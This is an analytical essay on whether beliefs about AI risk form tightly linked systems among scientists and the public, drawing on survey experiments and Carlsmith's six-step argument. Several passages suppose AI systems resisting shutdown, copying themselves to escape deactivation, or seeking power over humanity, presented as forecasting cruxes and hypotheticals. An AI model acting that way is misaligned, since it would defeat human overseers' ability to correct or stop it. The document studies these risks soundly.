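The most direct comparison between AI scientists and the public comes from Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. She asked US-based scientists who had published on AI to rate the likelihood of five benefits and five harms. Her analysis covered 2,199 scientists and dropped one benefit and one harm that didn't fit the benefit and harm scales. *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, had already studied how 2,700 American adults rated the same items.

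The largest class of scientists (41%) expected both large benefits and large harms, compared with 29% of the public. Another 21% of scientists expected mainly harms, compared with 33% of the public. The public sample had no equivalent to the 23% of scientists who expected large benefits and few harms.

Bao compares classes and averages, not correlations, but her figures for the scientists allow a rough estimate of tightness. She reports Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of k questions. It implies a mean correlation of roughly:

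mean r = α / (k − (k − 1) × α)

The alphas were 0.81 for the four benefits and 0.77 for the four harms, which imply mean correlations between items of about 0.52 and 0.46. The correlation for harms is almost the same as the 0.48 that Clearer Thinking found for the public's concerns. This shows that worries about AI can correlate at near 0.5 among people who know more about it too, though not that the groups are equally constrained, because the questions were different.

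The scientists' opinions on benefits and harms were nearly independent. Each score explained only 0.8% of the variation in the other, which implies a correlation of about 0.09 in size. In American politics, a single dimension describes elites better than it describes the public. But describing the scientists' opinions on AI seems to require at least two dimensions, one for hope and one for worry, while the German public's ratings come closer to a single scale from good to bad.

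The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because Bao asked how likely the outcomes were, while Brauner and colleagues asked how risky and useful they were. A large group within the American public also expected both benefits and harms. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers frame their questions, which applies to these comparisons.

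Bao asked about social harms, such as inequality, lost jobs and threats to personal liberty, but not about catastrophe. A scientist could rate all of these harms likely and still dismiss the idea of uncontrollable machines.

### Has party begun to organise opinion on AI?

Political parties could link the public's opinions on AI more closely by showing people which views go together. Borwein and colleagues argue that this has started. The beliefs they measured already divided voters along party lines. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a person's party as a predictor of their stance on regulating AI. Their study appeared in a journal in 2026, but Borwein and colleagues ran the survey in November 2023.

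Other evidence suggests that party matters little so far. In the Clearer Thinking survey, how conservative or progressive people were did not predict their overall concern about AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that opinions of AI scientists were less politicised than opinions of climate scientists. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Eileen Yam of Pew, calls AI a rare topic that mostly unites Americans regardless of politics.

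The choice of questions may explain much of this disagreement. Only two of Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns correlated with political leaning. Conservatives worried slightly less about AI causing inequality (−0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), both subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Borwein and colleagues asked about jobs, wages and prices, which have also long divided parties. Party seems to matter most where a question about AI resembles an older dispute. Worry about superintelligence and the loss of human control showed no link to political leaning, although a survey of 403 people could easily miss a correlation below 0.1.

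Americans disagree enough about AI that parties could organise their opinions. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, while the rest accepted it or were undecided. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project by Magistro that will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. If parties are organising these beliefs, the four types should become more closely aligned with the parties over that period.

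AI scientists' opinions on AI also vary with their politics. In Bao's sample, those who were more conservative on economic and social issues expected slightly fewer harms and slightly more benefits. The standardised effects were only about 0.1, so ideology explains little of how scientists' opinions are linked.

### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have put the same premises about AI catastrophe to researchers and the public and then compared how strongly the answers correlate within each group. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, describes a Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, but it compares how optimistic the two groups were, not how their answers correlate. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 5,510 Canadians with 1,100 of their local politicians rather than with AI experts, and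 it covers the economy rather than catastrophe.

A suitable survey would ask both groups the same questions about separate steps of the argument: when very capable systems will arrive, whether they will have goals of their own, whether they will resist being switched off, and whether people could stop them. It would then ask about the overall danger. To limit the effect of answering habits, agreement should mean more concern on half the items and less on the other half, and some questions should ask for probabilities or a choice between two statements. An "I haven't thought about this" option would keep some people from inventing an opinion.

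Researchers and the public would both have to answer the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, so that an analyst could correct for noise. If answers had a reliability of 0.8 among researchers and 0.5 among the public, a true correlation of 0.40 in both groups would appear, uncorrected, as 0.32 among researchers and 0.20 among the public. The study should report both corrected and uncorrected figures, because unstable answers may reflect weak opinions instead of bad questions.

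The analysis should also separate people by how familiar they are with the subject. Clearer Thinking found almost no relationship between self-reported knowledge of AI and overall concern (−0.06), but this result is about how worried people were, not how tightly their opinions were linked. Only 10 of its participants called themselves experts. A short test of concepts such as instrumental convergence, with one invented term to catch people who claim to know more than they do, would be better than asking people to rate themselves. Safety researchers should be analyzed as a separate group, because the difference between their opinions and everyone else's can create correlations when the groups are combined, as it probably did in Field's survey.

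Such a study would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true correlations of 0.25 and 0.40 on one pair of questions. Dividing both groups by familiarity would roughly double that number. The study should measure whether people within each group link their opinions in the same way, as well as how tightly they link them, because opposite links can cancel out in an average correlation.

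If thinking about a subject is what links people's opinions on it, as Converse believed, then people familiar with AI risk should have more tightly linked opinions than unfamiliar people, among both experts and the public. The opinions of a machine-learning researcher who rarely thinks about catastrophe should be linked much as loosely as those of an accountant who rarely thinks about it. If researchers had more tightly linked opinions than the public even at the same level of familiarity, the explanation would more likely be their training or the people they associate with.

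## When one belief changes, do the linked beliefs change too?

Suppose researchers who think people can always switch off an AI also tend to think catastrophic risks are overstated. An accident then convinces one of them that the off switch can fail. Dynamic constraint is strong if she also starts to worry more about catastrophe, but the correlation across researchers doesn't show whether she will.

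In his Niskanen Center interview, Brandt describes data collected from the same people over ten years. The correlations between people's positions in a single survey closely matched those between their average positions over the whole period, so the single-survey correlations mostly reflected lasting differences between people. He concludes that such correlations show where a society is divided but can't predict how someone who changes her mind on one issue will move on another.

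Correlations can also miss dynamic constraint, as Coppock and Green point out. Suppose researchers' opinions on timing and control are uncorrelated, and some news makes everyone expect capable systems a little sooner. If that change makes everyone more pessimistic about control by the same amount, each person's opinion on control has changed in response to their opinion on timing, but the correlation is still zero.

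Some political scientists have studied how opinions moved after major events, such as the thaw in American–Soviet relations or the attacks of 11 September 2001. But such an event can affect many opinions directly. A dramatic AI accident could change researchers' views on timing, control and regulation at once, even if none of those views influenced the others. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing information that bears on only one belief, giving it to a random part of the sample, and then measuring everyone's other beliefs.

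### What an experiment can rule out

Coppock and Green describe such an experiment with four variables. Z is the information, A is the attitude it concerns (the target), B is another attitude, and I is the belief system that may connect the two. Nobody can observe I directly. Z may influence I, A, and B; I may influence A and B; and A may influence B.

They assume that chance alone determines who receives the information, that the attitudes (A and B) don't affect the belief system (I), and that I influences either both attitudes or neither. That leaves five independent yes-or-no choices about which influences to include, which give 2⁵ = 32 possible diagrams.

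In their definition, attitudes are dynamically constrained only if the information affects them through the belief system. Z must influence I, and I must influence both attitudes. The other three influences may be present or absent, so 2³ = 8 diagrams qualify. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Supplementary Materials*, sort all 32 by the result that each would produce:

| What the information changes | Diagrams | Diagrams with dynamic constraint |
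|---|---|---|
| A only | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 |

If only the targeted attitude changes, the change did not spread to the linked one. If both change, the result is ambiguous, because the information may have affected the linked attitude directly.

Converse's definition seems wider. He asked whether a change in one belief would require a change in another, so a direct influence of A on B would presumably count. For example, a researcher could conclude that AI is more dangerous because off switches would fail, without having any general outlook on machines. If only the targeted belief changes, that is evidence against both direct influence and influence through a general outlook.

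Averages can still hide people adjusting in opposite directions. In the earlier example of safety researchers and open-source developers, news that powerful AI was close might make the safety researchers more supportive of restrictions and the developers more opposed to them. Average support for restrictions could then stay the same even though everyone had adjusted.

### Four newspaper articles

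For their main test, Coppock and Green used four real libertarian opinion pieces. One argued for funding transport through travellers' fees rather than taxes, one for a flat income tax, and one for private insurance for veterans. The fourth defended Wall Street. Participants read one piece or none, then answered four questions on each of the four subjects.

The experiment used three samples. Two came from the public, one through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk and one through the survey company Lucid. The third, an elite sample, came from mailing lists of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. In the elite sample, 97% read the news at least daily. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

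| | Mechanical Turk | Lucid | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,001 | 2,524 | 2,181 |
| Average correlation within a subject | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Average correlation between subjects | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Average effect on the target subject | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Average effect on the other subjects | 0.004 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The elites showed more static constraint, as Converse would have expected. But in all three samples the articles changed opinions on their own subject and almost nothing else. Of 48 effects on target questions, 39 were statistically significant. Of 144 effects on other questions, nine were significant, where chance alone would produce about seven, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In follow-up surveys of the elites after ten days, and of the Mechanical Turk sample after ten days and a month, the direct effects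 had lasted but had not spread to other questions.

Averaged over the three samples, the effect on other subjects was −1.7% of the effect on the target, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. (The article printed 1.4%, which its *Errata* corrects.) For elites alone the estimate was 6.4%, but the interval ran from about −26% to 26%, so the results are consistent with elites' opinions on other subjects moving by as much as a quarter of the change on the target.

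The subjects were also quite far apart. All four articles criticised government, so a reader might have become more sceptical of government in general, but someone can decide that the railways waste money without learning anything about veterans' hospitals. The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically turn a specific lesson into a general principle. It is weaker evidence about closely connected beliefs, such as whether an AI can be switched off and whether it is dangerous.

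### Attitudes that are closer together

Coppock and Green therefore ran a second study on religious objections to gay rights. They asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half of participants, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". The added phrase raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points in a larger replication.

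Four other questions covered officials who object to issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, a ban on same-sex marriage, and prayer in public schools. Answers to all five questions were correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Yet participants who had read about religious employers did not become more sympathetic to religious objections in other cases. In the replication, they were slightly less willing to excuse the officials.

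This study may not have changed anyone's attitude. A person can consistently believe that religious employers deserve an exemption and that other employers don't. If respondents believed both, the two versions of the question were about different things, and there was no change that could spread to linked beliefs.

The third study avoids this problem because it changed a factual belief. It reanalysed and repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people a graph of American income inequality. One version used a vertical axis from 0 to 100, which made the increase look small. The other zoomed in, which made it look dramatic. In the original data, the zoomed-in graph raised the share of people who believed that inequality had increased dramatically from 39% to about 66%. But people's views of how fair the economic system was did not change by a statistically significant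 amount. On a scale of support for the system, people who saw the dramatic graph scored 0.18 standard deviations lower in the original study and 0.07 lower in the replication.

These results don't show that people who revise a belief leave closely related ones alone. Weighted by their precision, they average about −0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.01, so the true effect could be zero. But the graph changed the factual belief of only about a quarter of participants. If the whole effect came from them, their support for the system fell by around 0.4 standard deviations, which is a substantial change. Coppock and Green don't make this calculation.

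Coppock and Green also acknowledge that people with the most tightly linked opinions may be the hardest to persuade, as the Causal Attitude Network model predicts. An experiment would then mainly show what happens in people with loosely linked opinions. The graphs' large effect on the factual belief only partly addresses this concern.

### Pointing out a contradiction

It is puzzling how elites' opinions became so closely correlated if elites don't adjust one when another changes. Coppock and Green suggest that other people push them towards consistency, and a small experiment in the second study showed how this might work.

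Participants said whether they generally preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted the president and Congress to spend more or less on education. In the original sample, 30% contradicted themselves, mostly by wanting a smaller government and more spending on education. In the replication, 24% did. The researchers pointed out the mismatch to a random half of these people and asked them about education again. Everyone then gave their views on five other areas of spending, including defence and health care.

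Scores for these answers run from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (increase all five). Supporters of small government averaged 0.32 when the survey didn't mention the contradiction and about 0.14 when it did. In the replication, the figures were 0.23 and 0.08. Politely asking about the contradiction thus removed more than half of their preference for higher spending, although on average they still wanted to spend more. Too few supporters of large government contradicted themselves to give a clear result.

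Coppock and Green infer that elites may hold consistent opinions because party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise them whenever they stray. This remains a hypothesis, because the participants were members of the public recruited through Lucid and the experiment didn't measure how often anyone criticises elites. Some participants may also have changed their answers to avoid looking foolish, without changing their minds.

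### Predicting where change will spread

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) got a more positive result in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They surveyed Americans in two experiments, with 3,004 and 2,999 participants. They used the first survey in each experiment to map the sample's attitudes as a network, then used the network to predict which other attitudes would change, and by how much, if someone changed a particular one. They registered the predictions in advance.

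In the second survey, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group whose attitude they tried to change. The targets were attitudes toward terrorism and banking in one experiment, and toward crime and banking in the other. The target attitudes changed, and so did some others. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, and changes in the other attitudes generally went with changes in the target.

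In his interview, Brandt says these secondary changes were "not big". Persuasion usually has small effects to begin with, and only part of any change spreads. He also says that in simulations where attitudes influence one another, changing one often leaves the others unchanged because the others reinforce one another.

The pattern may also arise because a message about terrorism makes readers think about closely related subjects, such as policing, and change their opinions on those directly. Attitudes near the target would then change more even if no attitude influenced another. Readers who paid more attention would change their minds on several subjects, so the changes would also be correlated. In Coppock and Green's terms, both A and B changed, a result compatible with 17 diagrams, nine of which have no dynamic constraint.

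### A cue that links two issues

The sociologist Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, tested whether change fails to spread because people don't think of the connection. In his model, holding beliefs that don't match is uncomfortable, but searching one's memory for beliefs to adjust takes effort. A person searches only if:

λ × (difference between the two beliefs)² > c × k

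λ is how much inconsistency bothers her, k is the cost of searching, and c is 1 without a cue and lower with one. Suppose that λ is 1 and k is 0.1, and that new information moves one belief from 0.5 to 0.7 while a related belief stays at 0.5. The discomfort is 0.2² = 0.04, which is less than 0.1, so she leaves the second belief alone. If a cue lowers c to 0.3, the cost falls to 0.03 and she adjusts it.

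Keskintürk registered this prediction in advance and tested it on 2,414 Americans. Everyone outside the control group saw either the dramatic inequality graph or an animation about social mobility, which is how easily people can move up or down the economic ladder. Half of the treatment groups also read a sentence linking the two subjects. After the graph, for example, they read that some experts think income inequality may be linked to differences in mobility.

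The information clearly changed beliefs about its own subject. Beliefs about the other subject did not change significantly, with or without the cue. Keskintürk reports that the effects on these beliefs in the groups with a cue were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible. For those groups, the abstract of the preprint, *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, is therefore a little too strong in describing these beliefs as unaffected.

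The cue was also weak. It told people that two subjects might be related, but after the inequality graph it didn't specify whether more inequality meant more mobility or less. Coppock and Green's query was much more direct, because it showed people that two of their own answers conflicted. When Keskintürk showed participants their answers on inequality and mobility, most considered them consistent and so saw no contradiction to resolve.

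### How far do the results conflict?

All these experiments found that persuasion mostly affects the belief it addresses. They differ on whether the effect on other beliefs is small or zero, and how closely the beliefs are linked may explain much of the difference. In the newspaper experiment, the articles generally changed answers to several questions about their own subject but not about other subjects. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt likewise found larger effects on more closely linked beliefs. Coppock and Green also cite an experiment in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights changed opinions on gay rights as well.

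However, distance can't explain everything. Inequality and the fairness of the economy are closely related, as are inequality and mobility, yet neither pair produced a clear effect. The published evidence may also be unrepresentative. Keskintürk knows at least a dozen researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint and usually found mixed or negative results. He says almost all such attempts stay unpublished, and he didn't plan to submit his own to a journal.

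The studies seem to show that changing one belief sometimes changes the beliefs most closely linked to it, but by much less, and rarely affects others unless someone points out a contradiction. Probably few of the participants specialised in the subject they read about. The clearest exceptions are the people in Coppock and Green's elite sample who worked in finance. Some of them read an article defending Wall Street, but the published results don't separate them from the other elites.

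### Field's reading experiment

Field tried to change the minds of AI experts. After they had rated his nine statements, he gave each of them one of four texts at random and asked them to rate the statements again. The texts were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals, Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid progress towards AGI, and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

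Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. Field thinks the lack of a clear change supports the idea that experts hold robust and coherent worldviews. But loosely linked beliefs would also stay the same if readers found the text unconvincing. Some did, including one who complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph.

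The experiment was also too small. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, the effects of two texts would have to differ by about 0.84 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce this to about 0.5. The newspaper articles moved the elites in Coppock and Green's study by only 0.22.

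If a target belief barely moves, an experiment can't show whether the change spreads to other beliefs. Suppose a better text moved its target by 0.22 and a tenth of that reached a second belief. Detecting the second effect would take about 12,000 people per text, even using their earlier answers. An experimenter would need either a far more persuasive text or a far larger sample than any survey of AI researchers has had.

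The texts also discussed several parts of the argument at once. If Russell's excerpt had changed opinions on both goals and off switches, it could have changed each directly, without one opinion affecting the other. A proper test would give people evidence about a single step, such as a demonstration that a system evaded shutdown, and then measure their opinions on timing, goals and the overall danger.

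### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics for the project by Rosenberg and colleagues mentioned earlier. Members of the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the concerned participants, who were all domain experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were domain experts.

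For eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants in both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
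| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap. Many participants also said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said it was because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. If these three people explained their own thinking accurately, a changed belief about society's response lowered their estimate of the overall danger, which is a small example of dynamic constraint.

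The project also looked for cruxes in a narrower sense, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers were expected to change people's estimates the most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's example, Eve puts the risk at 3% whether or not a major cyberattack happens first, so the cyberattack question is not a crux for her.

For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some other event at 20%. Her estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event occurred and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average 25%. The average should match her current estimate, because if she expected to become less worried, she should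 be less worried already.

The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether ARC Evals, which tests AI systems and is now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain abilities to act on their own, including resisting deactivation outside a controlled environment. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk.

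Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things no one will learn by 2030. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

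The groups' answers were much closer when the question was about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. They may have disagreed mainly about how fast things would happen, but this question also covered a wider range of outcomes, so it's hard to know whether the longer period or the wider range brought the answers closer.

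The figures come from only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and may not apply to AI researchers generally. The 5% also depends on participants' predictions of how they would react to evidence, and the political experiments give some reason to doubt that people adjust their beliefs as much as consistency requires.

### Would settling one crux settle the dispute?

Answering one important question could push two sides further apart, though people who look for cruxes often hope it will bring them together. Suppose a concerned researcher, Maya, puts the risk at 25%, and a sceptic, Leo, puts it at 1%. They wait to learn whether AI systems can resist shutdown by 2030.

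| | Maya | Leo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Estimate if systems can resist shutdown | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| Estimate if they can't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

These figures are consistent if Maya thinks a positive answer is 60% likely and Leo thinks it is 10% likely. A positive answer would make Leo more than five times as worried as before, but the gap between them in percentage points would grow because Maya would become more worried too.

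The lack of dynamic constraint is another obstacle. Suppose, based on the institute's list, that a catastrophe requires four steps: AI surpasses people in time, it develops dangerous goals, it can kill everyone, and society fails to stop it. Maya now gives each step a 70% chance if the previous ones have happened, and Leo gives each 18%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 24% for her and 0.1% for him, close to the two groups' starting estimates.

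If Leo adopts Maya's view of one step and nothing else changes, his estimate rises only to 0.4%. If his other three beliefs also move a tenth of the way towards hers, which would be a large shift compared with those in the newspaper experiment, his estimate rises to 0.9%. He would have to adopt her view of all four steps to match her estimate.

If Maya instead adopts Leo's view of a single step, her estimate falls from 24% to about 6%, which closes roughly three quarters of the gap. In this example, resolving one crux could settle much of the dispute if the evidence favoured the sceptics, but hardly any of it if the evidence favoured the concerned side. Maya's estimate would fall only if she recalculated it after changing her mind about the step, and the political experiments suggest that people may not do this unless asked.

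## Which links between beliefs about AI risk does logic require?

Maya estimates the overall danger by multiplying her probabilities for four steps, so if she loses confidence in one step, she has to lower the overall estimate. The arithmetic doesn't require her to change her mind about the other three. If researchers' opinions on separate steps are correlated, something other than the arithmetic must link them, though that link could still be good reasoning.

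### Contradictions that people don't notice

Converse thought that pure logic constrains only very narrow parts of a belief system. In his example, it is contradictory to want higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. Any two of these wishes are compatible, since someone who wants to spend more and collect less, for instance, can accept a larger deficit. If equal numbers of people held each of the seven consistent combinations of yes and no on the three wishes, any two wishes would correlate at only −0.17. Even a logical rule that everyone obeys may therefore be hard to see in a table of correlations.

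People don't reliably obey such rules either. Converse reported that Americans who wanted more government welfare services tended to insist most on lower taxes, even if that meant putting off important things. He explained that people feel a contradiction only if they bring the ideas together in one belief system. A legislator known for cutting taxes and balancing budgets will usually oppose new welfare spending too, but a voter who supports him for the tax cuts may never have connected the two.

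An experiment by the psychologist William McGuire suggests that people can repair contradictions once they think about the ideas together. McGuire used syllogisms. One about AI would be "all advanced systems make plans, all systems that make plans resist shutdown, so all advanced systems resist shutdown". He scattered the statements from a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without mentioning that they were connected. When the students answered the same questionnaire a week later, their answers were measurably more consistent. Converse concluded that merely thinking about related ideas at around the same time had made the students notice the inconsistencies.

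McGuire's result seems to conflict with the later experiments in which a change in one political belief rarely spread to others. But his conclusions followed logically from his premises, whereas a rise in inequality, the subject of Keskintürk's graph, doesn't logically imply anything about social mobility. McGuire's result also creates a problem for surveys, because asking researchers about every step of an argument and then about its conclusion may prompt them to make their answers consistent, which would strengthen the links the survey is meant to measure.

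### A six-step argument for catastrophe

Converse thought that someone could, with great effort, turn parts of Marxism into something like a set of logical propositions, but that many sophisticated people had found Marxism's logic compelling without ever seeing it in that form. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out one version of the argument about AI risk in that form. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which later funded the eight-week debate.

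Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gave each step of the argument a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps are true.

| Step (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
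|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
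| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was not very confident in these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being true, so any six numbers between 0% and 100% are consistent with one another. A researcher can give step 1 a probability of 5% and step 4 a probability of 90%, because the 90% applies only if the first three steps come true. But her estimate of the overall danger can't logically be lower than the product of all six probabilities.

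The probability of a catastrophe of this kind can be higher than the probability that all six steps are true, because the catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. A person who accepts all six steps is therefore logically required to accept the conclusion, but a person who rejects a step can still accept it without contradiction. Carlsmith would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that a step was false.

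The wording of a survey can create logical links that Carlsmith's version avoids. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as plainer claims, including that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some capable systems with such goals will seek power. Anyone who accepts the second claim has to accept the first, so answers to the two should be correlated even if respondents agree on nothing else.

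### Entailment, evidence and irrelevance

Pairs of beliefs about AI risk can be related in three ways. The first is entailment, where one belief can't be true unless the other is. For example, "AI systems of the kind Carlsmith describes will cause a catastrophe by 2070" entails "people will be able to build such systems by 2070". A person who gives the second statement a 10% chance can't consistently give the first more than 10%, but she can still think that such systems would almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some later century.

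Entailment works in one direction, so the correlation between two beliefs can be low even when nobody contradicts themselves. Suppose that 70 of 100 researchers think such systems are likely by 2070, and that 10 of those 70 also think a catastrophe is likely by then. None of the other 30 do, because that would be a contradiction. The correlation is (10 × 30 − 60 × 0) / √(70 × 30 × 10 × 90), or 0.22. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, another measure of association, would be 1.

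In other pairs, one belief is evidence for the other without guaranteeing it. If capable systems arrive soon, there is less time to learn how to control them, which is a reason to expect more danger. Carlsmith notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. But timing also affects how much we can learn about future systems from today's. A researcher who finds current systems easy to control might be reassured by short timelines, because the first very capable systems would then probably resemble the ones she has tested. A person's other beliefs can therefore affect how strongly one belief supports another, and sometimes whether it counts for or against it.

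The belief that AIs will be tools without goals of their own supports the belief that people can always turn them off, but doesn't logically require it. A tool has no reason to resist, yet hospitals and power companies might come to depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

Carlsmith's figures allow a rough estimate of the evidential link between incentives and step 3. He gives step 3 a probability of 40% if there are strong incentives to build the systems. In a shorter version of the argument that omits the step about incentives, he lowers this to 35%, because a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive without them. He thinks strong incentives are 80% likely, which implies a probability of about 15% for step 3 without them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). A researcher who reasons like Carlsmith but doubts that the incentives will be strong should therefore be less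 confident about step 3 too. This reason for a correlation disappears if survey respondents are all asked to assume that the incentives exist.

Some pairs of beliefs have no bearing on each other. Carlsmith's first step is a forecast about whether engineers can build advanced AI by 2070. His last step is about whether humanity's loss of power would be bad, which is largely an ethical question, since someone might think that a future run by AI systems could be good. If researchers' answers to these two questions were strongly correlated, neither entailment nor evidence would explain the correlation.

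### Independent premises in a correlated set

People who reason well from unrelated premises can still look as if they hold a bundle of opinions. Suppose that each researcher rates three premises, A, B and C, and adds the ratings together to get her overall worry, D. The ratings vary equally from person to person, and someone's rating of one premise doesn't help to predict her ratings of the others. If each premise has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), D has a variance of 3. The covariance of A and D, which measures how far they move together, is 1, because the only part of D that moves with A is A itself. The correlation is therefore:

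r = covariance of A and D / √(variance of A × variance of D) = 1 / √(1 × 3) = 0.58

B and C also correlate with D at 0.58. The premises don't correlate with one another, but the mean over all six pairs is still (3 × 0.58 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 0.29. By this measure the researchers would look slightly more constrained than Converse's American public did on domestic issues (0.23), although he used a different coefficient.

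Other measures of tightness would give the same impression. The first factor would account for 50% of the variation in the four answers, compared with 25% for unrelated answers, and D would lie on every shortest path between premises. Adding a second question about the overall danger that everyone answers the same way as the first would raise the mean correlation to 0.45. Field's diagram also has three premise items and two conclusion items.

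Carlsmith multiplies his steps instead of adding them, but the result is similar. If researchers' probabilities for three steps are independent and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each correlates with the product at 0.49, and the mean correlation over all six pairs of steps and product is 0.25. The number of premises matters more than whether they are multiplied or added. With six independent premises that add up to a conclusion, each correlates with it at 0.41, and the mean over all 21 pairs falls to 0.12. Dividing an argument into smaller steps would make the beliefs in it look less tightly linked, even if the reasoning were of the same kind.

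We would therefore expect correlations between premises and conclusion among people who base their worry on reasons. Finding none would suggest that their worry came from something the survey hadn't asked about. Correlations among the premises need a different explanation, unless the wording makes one premise entail another. Most measures of tightness average both kinds of pairs together, which hides this distinction.

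### Premises that share evidence

One objection is that the premises of a real argument are rarely independent, because the same evidence can support several of them. Suppose an experiment shows an AI system copying itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. A researcher who finds the experiment convincing has good reason to become more confident both that AI systems will have goals of their own and that people will be unable to switch them off.

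If such evidence accounts for a quarter of the variation in each of the three ratings, the premises will correlate with one another at 0.25. Each will correlate with the total at 0.71, and the mean correlation over all six pairs will rise from 0.29 to 0.48. These researchers' opinions would look much more tightly bundled, even though each researcher had responded sensibly to the evidence. Correlated premises are therefore not by themselves a sign of bias or groupthink.

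However, shared evidence can produce a correlation only if some researchers have missed it or find it less convincing than others do, because evidence that changes everyone's beliefs equally leaves correlations unchanged. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suspects that much of his disagreement with a group of superforecasters is about how to weigh various considerations, rather than which ones are relevant.

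People may also weigh evidence according to the conclusion they are already moving towards. Simon and Holyoak (2002) describe "coherence shifts", which turn ambiguous inputs into coherent decisions. A researcher might therefore find the shutdown experiment more convincing because she is already worried.

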